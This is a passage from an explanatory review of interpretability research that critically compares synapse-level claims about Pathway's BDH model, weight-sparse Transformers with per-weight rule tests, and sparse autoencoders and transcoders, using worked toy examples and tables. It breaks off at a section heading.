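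Another result gives some evidence that the memory as a whole matters. Kosowski and colleagues trained a version in which the error at one token could not adjust what the model had written into memory at earlier tokens. This version still learned some language but lost the ability to match concepts across languages during translation. Its loss on English was between 0.75 and 1.05, worse than the 0.65 of a model that ignores the source. Learning what to write into memory therefore seems essential for connecting "livre sterling" with "British Pound". The change affected every synapse, so the experiment can't show whether the currency synapse has a special role.

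### From a few synapses to a monitoring tool

The paper makes its strongest claim in the abstract, which describes individual synapses that strengthen whenever the model "hears or reasons about a specific concept". In the section on the experiment, Kosowski and colleagues say they identified "a few synapses", and their summary of findings limits the claim to "some basic features".

Pathway makes a broader claim in its August 2026 explainer: "Individual synapses in BDH-GPU encode semantic concepts, not tokens." It doesn't limit this to a few synapses or basic features. It also says the currency synapse reacts to all mentions of currencies, and calls the p-value below 10⁻¹⁴ proof of interpretability. The evidence is still the 2025 experiment, and a p-value from one synapse, however small, can't support a claim about the other 2.4 billion in its layer.

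Pathway also suggests that users may be able to see which concepts are most active during a decision, diagnose unexpected behaviour and intervene when a model starts to go wrong by monitoring its synapses in real time.

Monitoring a known synapse would take little computation. At each token, a program needs the y activity of one neuron and the x activities of the other neuron and its rotation partner. With these it can update the pair's two synapses in a handful of multiplications, without building the full table. Deciding which synapses to watch is the hard part. Someone has to write example sentences for each concept, search an enormous table and check the result on new text. For a concept such as deception, even writing good examples would be difficult.

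This also qualifies a broader claim in Pathway's *BDH Explainer*, the introduction to the series, that interpretability comes from the architecture itself rather than from explanations added afterwards. The architecture gives every pair of neurons a fixed address. But Kosowski and colleagues found out what one address meant by searching a trained model with labelled sentences, much as a researcher might search an ordinary network for a currency neuron. Neither the paper nor the explainer reports an experiment that changes a synapse and observes the effect on the output.

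Pathway's other recent statements add little evidence about synapses. Pathway's *The Equations of Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers could study when memories dominate, errors grow or sparse activity breaks down, and then allow a model to run only where these quantities stay within limits. This different approach to safety could work even if no synapse matched a human concept. The conclusion to Pathway's explainer series covers puzzles, long texts and the cost of running models, but reports no new synapse experiment. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed the company's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska. The published outline has sections on fast weights, continual learning and cost, but none on interpretability.

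The experiment would be worth repeating on the company's newest model. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solves visual puzzles after seeing a few examples. In one test, each puzzle defined a new code that replaced some colours with others, and the system had to apply it to new sequences. It gave the right answer in all 96 cases, with codes of two to eight colours. If single synapses hold concepts, a particular synapse might hold "red becomes blue". Outsiders can't check, because the update rules are proprietary and the independent auditors had no access to the trained weights. *BDH-CQ* nevertheless describes the 2025 paper as having established BDH's interpretability properties.

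### The comparison with the brain

Kosowski and colleagues present BDH as a possible model of how the brain handles language. They match its synapses with biological ones that strengthen or weaken for minutes at a time, a period they equate with up to hundreds of tokens. They also note that the brain may have neurons devoted to single concepts. The best-known evidence for such neurons comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from electrodes implanted in patients with epilepsy and found one neuron that responded to very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name. These findings make it more plausible that a small part of a network can respond to a concept across different forms, as the currency synapse does across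 languages. But they concern neurons, so they support reading single neurons as concepts at least as much as reading single synapses that way.

The idea that synapses hold short-term memories also has a basis in neuroscience. Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks set out the best-known theory in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008). They proposed that calcium left over from recent firing temporarily strengthens a neuron's outgoing synapses, so that a memory can last for about a second with little or no activity. This change depends only on the sending neuron, whereas a change in a BDH synapse depends on both neurons. In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior* (2017), Wolff, Jochim and colleagues found that a neutral flash could reveal what people were remembering even when their ongoing brain activity gave no detectable sign of it. This fits a memory stored in synapses,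 but recordings from outside the skull can't pick out single connections. Hebb's rule, "fire together, wire together", is also an incomplete account of how the brain learns. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a mechanism that lets the brain learn across longer timescales than the rule can explain. Kosowski and colleagues acknowledge that their paper did not aim to work out the brain's rules, and suggest experiments as a next step.

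## The view that trained weights can be read once most are set to zero

A trained weight in an ordinary model is hard to read because so many other weights act alongside it. The currency detector in the earlier example had this problem with only two incoming weights. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train a Transformer with almost all of its weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron with a few connections, and then try to read those.

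They hope that setting most weights to zero will shorten the list of connections and also push training to keep each concept in one place or a few, because a neuron with only a few inputs can't easily combine a concept scattered over hundreds of places. BDH's trained weights are under no such pressure, so findings from weight-sparse Transformers don't apply to them, and apply even less to its synapses.

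### Training with a limited number of connections

The models are small Transformers, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, and were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. Each layer has an attention part and a block of neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Layers pass information through a list of numbers attached to each token, usually 2,048 numbers long. Each position in the list is called a channel. Every part of the model reads from some channels and adds its result to others.

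At each training step, the algorithm adjusts all the weights in the usual way. It then keeps a limited number of weights in each table, choosing the largest regardless of sign, and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a table of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 would become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The algorithm keeps adjusting the zeroed weights, so a deleted connection can return if its weight grows large enough to displace another. The limit starts at the full number of weights and shrinks over the first half of training.

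Gao and colleagues make one exception, giving the model a full table of how strongly each token predicts the next, so that it doesn't use its few connections to memorise common pairs.

Even a sparse model has far too many connections to read at once, so the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task alone. Every neuron, every attention entry and every point where a part of the model reads or writes a channel has a switch. Turning off a switch freezes that component at its average value over the training text, so it can no longer carry information about the current example. An optimiser learns which switches to turn off by balancing the remaining circuit's size against its error. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

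The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with the same overall prediction error. In the reverse test, ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the training on a collection of simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori's main objection is that the pruning can produce circuits that don't match what the full model does.

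### The string-closing circuit, weight by weight

The circuit that closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark has nine weights, all of which Gao and colleagues show in a diagram. In the examples, the string opens inside a bracket, as in print("hello"), and the bracket and the quotation mark form one token.

| Weights | From | To | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | channel 207 | neuron 863 | makes the neuron active on a double mark |
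| 1 | channel 205 | neuron 2790 | makes the neuron active on a single mark |
| 2 | neurons 863 and 2790 | channel 985 | record that a string opened here; both weights have the same sign |
| 2 | neurons 863 and 2790 | channel 460 | record the type of mark; the weights have opposite signs |
| 1 | channel 985 | the key of an attention head | lets later tokens find the opening mark |
| 1 | channel 460 | the value of the same head | supplies the type of mark to be copied |
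| 1 | the output of the head | channel 83 | writes the copied type at the current token |

Suppose a string opens with a double quotation mark. Neuron 863 is active at that token and neuron 2790 is silent, so channel 985 indicates an opening mark and channel 460 becomes positive. When the model has to close the string a few tokens later, the attention head's query, which is always the same, matches the opening mark's key. The head copies the positive value from channel 460 into channel 83, which raises the probability of a double mark. If the string opens with a single mark, neuron 2790 is active instead, so channel 460 and then channel 83 become negative.

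Each weight's function here can be described in one line, at least within this task. To test whether the descriptions hold elsewhere, Gao and colleagues looked at the values the head writes to channel 83 across all the training text. These are positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. They chose this example because it is so clean. Describing the query as constant is less accurate. Fixing it at one value across all the training text harms performance about 18% as much as removing the head's output entirely, so variation in the query has a small effect that the description leaves out.

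The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 may serve purposes that understanding the circuit does not reveal. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

Gao and colleagues also predicted mistakes from a second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside a list. If this account is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the model to close a flat list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. Both errors occurred, and long lists also caused the second error in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting new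 mistakes is stronger evidence for the account than a plausible diagram. But the channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

They also tried to understand an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, together with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. This is a promising way to find readable activity in a dense model, but it doesn't make the dense model's own weights readable.

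### A test for one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead asked whether a short description can cover a weight's influence on any input text. They applied the same automated procedure to four models: the Python model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of each model.

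For each weight, the procedure works as follows:

1. It runs the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the weight set to zero, and measures how much the predictions differ at each token.
2. It collects the most affected tokens, which together account for 90% of the total difference, along with up to eight tokens of context on either side.
3. It gives these examples to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash in the main experiments, which writes a short Python function. The function looks at a position in the text and returns true if the weight should matter there.
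4. It tests the function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function returns true.

The procedure repeats the third step to get 100 candidate rules and keeps the best. To score a rule f, it compares four values of the cross-entropy, or average prediction error:

- CE₀ is the error of the normal model.
- CE_∅ is the error with the weight removed everywhere, and ΔCE = CE_∅ − CE₀ is the total damage.
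- CE_f is the error when the weight works only where the rule holds.
- CE_¬f is the error when the weight works only where the rule does not hold.

The scores are then

recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

inverse(f) = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / ΔCE

score(f) = min(recovery(f), 1 − inverse(f))

Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored only at positions where the rule holds. Inverse is the share that disappears when it is restored only at the other positions. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and hold at no more than half of all positions.

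One weight in the Python model has the rule "the token is 'import' or 'from'", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. The next table uses invented numbers for a similar weight. Removing the weight everywhere adds 4 units of error.

| Rule | Error added, weight on only where the rule holds | Recovery | Error added, weight on only elsewhere | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "import" or "from" | 0.4 | 0.90 | 3.8 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
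| "import" only | 1.6 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| a random half of all tokens | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| any Python keyword | 0.2 | 0.95 | 3.9 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| every token | 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second rule fails because it misses half of what the weight does. The third shows that a random rule can't score above 0.5, since it recovers damage only in proportion to the number of tokens it covers. The last rule scores perfectly but is useless, and only the limit on how often a rule may hold excludes it.

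The fourth rule covers many keywords on which the weight has no effect, but the test doesn't penalize this because restoring the weight there does no harm. The rule even scores higher than the more precise first rule because it also covers a few stray effects. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim intend the inverse as a guard against rules that are too broad, but it can't detect this kind of excess. In most of their published examples, recovery and inverse add up to roughly 1, so the inverse is seldom much of a separate check. A passing rule therefore shows where the weight has its effect, but the weight may have a narrower role than the rule suggests.

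The procedure guards more strictly against chance results. The best of 100 rules may fit the text only by chance, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided the text into 12 slices. They wrote and chose the rule on one slice, then checked it on others that the language model had never seen.

### How many weights pass

The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that pass, with standard errors. The first column uses the text used to write the rule, and the second uses one new slice of text. The "robust" rate, the strictest, uses ten further slices and includes a weight only if its average score passes and is reliably above what an uninformative rule would get.

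| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% ± 3.9 | 35.3% ± 3.9 | 15.0% ± 1.7 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% ± 1.5 | 17.2% ± 1.4 | 9.6% ± 1.1 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% ± 1.4 | 9.0% ± 1.2 | 1.5% ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% ± 0.9 | 5.0% ± 0.6 | 0.4% ± 0.3 |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's on a single new slice and more than six times as high on the robust measure, since most of the dense model's apparent successes disappear when the test is repeated.

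The paper's abstract gives a different range for sparse models, 12–31%, which matches none of the three columns, and the paper doesn't explain where it comes from. An earlier conference abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the rates on one new slice. The robust rates are safer to quote, and by that measure roughly one in every seven to ten nonzero weights in the sparse models has a readable role.

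Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between weights rather than the choice of text. It was around 85–90% in the sparse models and 47% in Pythia. A weight that scores high in a sparse model will therefore probably score high on other text of the same kind. In Pythia, about half of the variation comes from the choice of text.

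The rates depend heavily on which language model writes the rules. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the share of weights that passed differed by up to about 30 percentage points, which is as large as most of the rates. Stronger rule writers found more passing rules, so a newer one would probably raise the rates again. The four tested models ranked in the same order with every rule writer, so the advantage of sparse models is much better established than any particular percentage.

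Part of the sparse models' advantage may come from the larger effect of each weight. A sparse model relies on a few weights, so removing one can noticeably raise the error, while a dense model relies on thousands, and the effect of removing one may be too small to measure. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect (a change in error of at least 0.0001) passed the robust test. The dense models had very few weights with an effect that large, and the Pythia sample had none. A low pass rate in a dense model could therefore mean that its weights have no simple role, or that their roles are too faint for this test to detect. In either case, a researcher would learn little about the model by reading its weights one by one.

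Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that weights set to zero are trivially interpretable, and that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters therefore have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because about 99% of the Python model's weights are zero and would count as explained before a researcher had examined any of the others.

### Nine weights that divide up "digits"

The best evidence for reading weights instead of neurons comes from a neuron in the Python model that is active mainly on numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a separate rule for each of its nine nonzero input weights. Some rules apply to one-digit numbers, others to two-digit or three-digit numbers, and the rest to digits in general or some other condition. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activity would just label it "detects digits".

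The tokens 7, 42 and 200 could all make the neuron active, and its activity alone might not distinguish them. If the rules are right, removing a weight for two-digit numbers should change the model's predictions at 42 and barely affect those at 7 and 200. The label "digits" would then describe the sum correctly but leave out that the neuron combines several narrower signals.

A neuron in Drori's sparse model shows the same thing with words. Its activity is highest on verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced", and lowest on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise its activity on verbs of speech. Three lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to commas and full stops, and three to specific words or phrases. The punctuation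 weights help explain the low activity on "is" and "are", which in these stories often come just after a comma or full stop.

This example is less clear than the digits. The weight for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, well below the pass mark, and its description is plausible mainly because it fits with those of its neighbours. The other 66 weights each had an effect too small to analyse, but the test can't rule out that they matter together.

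The circuit's quotation-mark neurons let a reader compare the two methods on the same weights. The weight from channel 207 to neuron 863 scores 0.99 on general code, and the weight from channel 205 to neuron 2790 scores 0.98, so both have a readable role well beyond the artificial task in which Gao and colleagues found them. Another of neuron 863's input weights scores 0, which shows that a neuron with a clear function can still have an unreadable input.

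### Rules about tokens and claims about concepts

These results concern when a weight matters, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim explicitly distinguish from what it computes. From the rule "the token is 'import' or 'from'", a researcher learns where to look for the weight's influence, but not whether the weight makes the name of a software library more likely to come next, suppresses a wrong continuation or corrects for another weight. Gao and colleagues did explain the string-closing circuit in that way, but it took them about a day's work per circuit.

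Whether an input weight matters at a given moment also depends largely on the rest of the network. If the channel feeding the weight is at zero, removing the weight changes nothing. A rule for one of the nine digit weights must therefore partly describe that channel, limited to the cases in which the neuron affects the output. This makes interpreting weights less separate from interpreting activity than the debate over the right unit can make it seem.

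Most of the rules are simple. The most common kind checks whether the current token is on a short list, and a smaller group also checks the token next to it. Even the longer rules rarely depend on more than two or three adjacent tokens. The claim about BDH's currency synapse is much stronger. If the synapse responds to the pound in both English and French because the pound is a currency, it represents something about meaning. A list of tokens could include currency names in several languages, but it would be a poor way to distinguish a pound of flour from a pound in a bank account.

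Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reply that the simplicity comes partly from their method. Short Python functions that examine nearby tokens can't test whether a phrase refers to a person, and they work poorly for anything that depends on a long stretch of text. A weight that mattered only for phrases about people would count as uninterpretable, however clear its role, so they regard their interpretability rates as lower bounds.

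One of their own tests supports this. A weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing mark while a string is still open. The best rule using only the current token scored −0.98, because the token alone doesn't show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. When rules could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. Only the language available for describing the weight had changed.

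A richer language for the rules would almost certainly make more weights readable. But the count of readable weights is not a reliable lower bound on the number with a precisely described role, because the test also accepts rules that are broader than the weight's actual role. It is also unclear how many weights with abstract roles these models contain. The sparse models learned from Python code and simple stories, and they are far smaller than the models people use. A model trained on parliamentary debates in several languages, like the one with the currency synapse, would be a better place to look for a trained weight that matters only when the text is about money.

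## The view that concepts must be found as learned features

Anyone who reads a synapse or a trained weight starts with an existing part of the network and asks which concept it represents. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) think this is the wrong place to start with a dense Transformer. If superposition is common, which some researchers deny, each concept is a direction across many neurons, and no one can tell what a neuron or weight is for without knowing these directions. An SAE is a second network that learns these directions from the model's activity. Researchers call each learned direction a feature.

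### One weight with two jobs

The earlier example with two neurons and three concepts shows why a weight is hard to interpret on its own. Currencies activate neuron 1, dogs activate neuron 2, and rain activates both at 0.7. Suppose each neuron has a trained weight to each of two output tokens, "fell" and "euro". The weights to "fell" are 1 from neuron 1 and 0 from neuron 2. The weights to "euro" are 1 from neuron 1 and −1 from neuron 2, as in the earlier currency detector.

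| Concept | Neurons 1 and 2 | Effect on "fell" | Effect on "euro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| currencies | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs | 0 and 1 | 0 | −1 |
| rain | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The weight from neuron 1 to "fell" is useful after both the pound and the rain, because both can fall. The −1 from neuron 2 to "euro" again cancels the effect of rain. It also makes "euro" less likely after dogs, which serves no purpose.

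Each of the four weights would be hard to explain from the weights alone, but someone who knew the three directions could calculate the six effects in the table, each of which starts from a single concept.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe an even tighter case, in which a model has to double the values of two features but has only one number to store them in. The model stores one feature as positive values and the other as negative values, so a single weight of 2 doubles both.

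### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activity at one place, such as the neurons of an MLP layer. Each token gives one list of numbers, x. The SAE then processes each list in three steps:

1. **Encoder.** For each feature, the SAE calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in x.
2. **ReLU.** It replaces negative sums with zero, so that most features are inactive.
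3. **Decoder.** It multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's activity and adds up the results, which gives an approximate copy of x.

In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained at the AI company Anthropic, the equations are

f = (W_e (x − b) + c)⁺

x̂ = W_d f + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here f is the list of feature activities, x̂ is the copy, and b and c are constants that the SAE learns. The columns of W_d are the feature directions, each of length 1. The first part of the loss measures how far the copy is from the original. The second part, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its importance.

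Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions from the example, b is zero and λ is 0.1. The following encoder would work:

- currencies: (x₁ − x₂)⁺
- dogs: (x₂ − x₁)⁺
- rain: (2.5 x₁ + 2.5 x₂ − 2.5)⁺

| Recorded activity x | Currencies, dogs, rain | Copy x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0, 0, 1 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
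| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 2.5 | (1.75, 1.75) | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 |

An SAE learns a separate feature for rain because of the penalty. It could also copy (0.7, 0.7) perfectly by combining 0.7 of currencies with 0.7 of dogs, but the penalty would then be 0.14 instead of 0.10.

The last row comes from a text that mentions both currencies and dogs, but the SAE wrongly gives a high value for rain. A better encoder could copy the activity exactly, but it would still give rain, because 1.43 of rain carries a smaller penalty than 1 of currencies plus 1 of dogs. SAEs therefore depend on concepts being rare enough that such combinations seldom occur. They also benefit from the size of real models, because two directions are much less likely to add up to a third when there are hundreds of neurons.

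Real SAEs have to learn all of this without concept labels. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer Transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded lists, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE produces numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages on which the feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of this procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One language model was given up to 15 passages and wrote a short description of the feature. A second model used the description to sort 100 new passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The share it sorted correctly is the feature's interpretability score.

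Researchers can also use a feature's effects to label it. They can multiply the feature's direction by the model's output weights to list the tokens it makes more likely.

The best-documented feature in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to Arabic script. That script made up only 0.13% of training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A very similar feature appeared in a second model trained from a different random start. Looking at single neurons would not have revealed the feature, because its direction gives 27 neurons a coefficient of at least 0.1, and the neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of languages.

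This is stronger evidence than Kosowski and colleagues have for their currency synapse, because it includes an ablation. But Arabic script is a much easier concept to identify, since a program can recognise it from its characters, and Bricken and colleagues say they picked it partly for that reason.

Even this feature misses some Arabic text. It doesn't activate on the prefix "al-", which activates a different feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) report that, in a much larger model, several features similarly seem to cover one broader topic between them. An inactive currency feature is therefore poor evidence that a text isn't about currencies.

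### A currency feature and the currency synapse

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists a currency feature in GPT-2 small. It comes from an SAE with 24,576 features that Joseph Bloom trained. One language model labelled it "phrases related to currency exchange rates in Japan", and a later model labelled it "references to currency, specifically the yen and other currencies". The token it promotes most is "yen", followed by "yuan". "Euros", "franc" and "dollar" are also in the top ten.

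| | Currency feature in GPT-2 small | Currency synapse in BDH |
|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | activity at the current token | joint activity of two neurons, added up over the text so far |
| Where it is | a direction across 768 numbers | one of about 151 million neuron pairs in a head |
| How researchers found it | by training an SAE without labels, then labelling the features | by searching for a pair that separates sentences with and without a concept |
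| What it can draw on | the current token and its position | everything the model has read |
| Published evidence | two automatic labels and a list of promoted tokens | a test on 100 sentences, and examples in four languages |

The feature can draw on so little information because Bloom's SAE reads the activity that enters the first layer. GPT-2 has by then only looked up the current token and added its position, so the feature can't distinguish "pound" as a weight from "pound" as money. SAEs on later layers don't have this limitation. The list of promoted tokens is also weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them. A direction that matches "yen" in the input will therefore automatically promote "yen" and tokens with similar entries in the output.

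The feature may be about the yen specifically. It is active on 0.007% of tokens, or about one in 14,000, which seems too few to cover all mentions of money in ordinary web text.

The synapse's main advantage is that it belongs to the model's own memory. An observer could add up the activity of a currency feature over a text and get a similar record, but GPT-2 wouldn't use that total. A closer comparison would be an SAE trained on a Transformer's state. Bricken and colleagues mention that their method could be applied to the keys of attention heads, which are part of that state. Someone could also train an SAE on BDH, either on its neurons or on the 256 numbers it stores for each neuron.

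The SAE's main advantage is that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Kosowski and colleagues could find a currency synapse only because they had written sentences about currencies. But their search starts with the concept a person cares about, and an SAE may have no feature for that concept.

### Does sparse activity prevent polysemantic neurons?

Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons would be readable from the start. They made activity increasingly sparse, until only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, since a direction can no longer involve several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

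They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. There are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model is always right in that context. In the other three, it has to guess among three tokens, which gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The average loss is ¾ × 1.10 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

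The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training will produce it. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. SAE training avoids this particular problem because it minimises squared error instead of the error in predicted probabilities.

The argument applies directly to BDH's neurons. BDH also learns by predicting the next token, and Pathway describes its neurons as monosemantic because they are rarely active. BDH has tens of thousands of neurons, so it has less need to use one neuron for several contexts than a model with a single neuron, but it also has far more than four contexts to distinguish.

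Pairs of neurons are a different matter. Suppose the model gains a second neuron, which is on for A and C.

| Context | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model can now distinguish all four contexts and predict perfectly. Both neurons are polysemantic, but a synapse between them would grow only in context A, so the counterexample doesn't rule out monosemantic synapses.

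It doesn't give much reason to expect them either. B has no synapse of its own in this example, because it is identified by neuron 1 being on while neuron 2 is off, and Hebb's rule can't record that in a single entry. Training rewards BDH for good predictions, whether or not its pairs are easy to read. BDH-GPU also compresses each neuron's synapses into 256 numbers before it uses them, so different concepts may have to share those numbers even if the synapses themselves are clean.

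### Connections between features

Researchers who have replaced neurons with features can also calculate how strongly one feature affects another. They usually do this with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a whole MLP layer. It reads the layer's input and predicts the layer's output through a small number of active features. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one as

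effect = activity of the earlier feature × (d · e)

where d is the direction in which the earlier feature writes, and e is the list of weights with which the later feature reads. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and e is (1, 0.5), the connection has a strength of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. When the earlier feature has an activity of 2, it adds 2 to the later one's input. The activity depends on the text, but the strength of the connection is fixed, like a trained weight.

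*Circuit Insights* introduces WeightLens, a method that uses such connections to label features without having a language model write the descriptions. It picks out tokens and earlier features whose connections to a feature are far stronger than the rest. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens, its labels were at least as good as those from existing methods. Features that depend on context need a second method, which also uses activity.

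Another approach, Anthropic's circuit tracing, graphs the features that are active on a single prompt and their effects on one another. Anything the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the method, each with 10 million features, on an 18-layer model. When each layer had its own transcoder, 37% of the influence on the output, weighted by strength, passed only through features. The share rose to 61% when features could write to several later layers. Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

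### Connections that have no purpose

A graph for one prompt shows only what happened on that prompt. A full account of the model would have to explain its connections in general, and many of them may be noise. In the earlier example, the connection of −1 between dogs and "euro" exists only because the model had to keep rain from raising "euro". Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights and say that avoiding them was the main reason for tracing one prompt at a time.

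Interference can easily outnumber the useful connections. In the pentagon of five features from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, the network needs only five of the 25 connections, those linking each feature to itself with a strength of 1. The other 20 are interference, with strengths of 0.31 between neighbouring features and −0.81 between features that are not neighbours.

Removing the weak connections isn't enough to separate useful connections from interfering ones. In a more complex toy model, Olah and colleagues found that the two kinds overlapped in size. They describe these results as preliminary.

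In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such connections in a trained one-layer Transformer. In one example, the model has reached the "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" and should predict "E". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection. Because it links two tokens, badly chosen features cannot explain it.

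The model's 2.9 million trained weights became about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% with the least effect on the output while raising the prediction error by only about 0.01, against a total of roughly 3.3, but this left about 100 million connections. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample helped predictions at least slightly on average. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would require 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better way to filter connections.

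BDH has a similar problem. The entries of D_x E also pass through a bottleneck, and Kosowski and colleagues built their graph of neurons from the largest entries. If useful and interfering entries overlap in size in BDH too, some of the strong connections in the graph could serve no purpose, like the one from "IN" to "utions".

### Features that split or absorb one another

The L1 penalty can also distort the concepts an SAE finds. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example of splitting, in which an SAE has one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general. Larger SAEs tend to split concepts more. The yen feature in GPT-2 could be a result of splitting, with other currencies having their own features.

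Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for female names and another for the name "Lily". Both should be active on "Lily". If their directions are at right angles and each has an activity of 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between them can produce the same copy with an activity of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. Training therefore tends to merge the general concept into the specific feature. The general feature ends up responding to every female name except Lily, and its label is unlikely to mention the exception. A currency feature could fail to respond to the yen for the same reason.

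Several groups are trying to prevent this by changing the training. *C²R* (2026), for example, adds a penalty for spreading one concept over several features. Synapses in BDH are not subject to an L1 penalty, so they lack that pressure to absorb each other. They could still have exceptions that nobody has looked for.

### Different runs find different features

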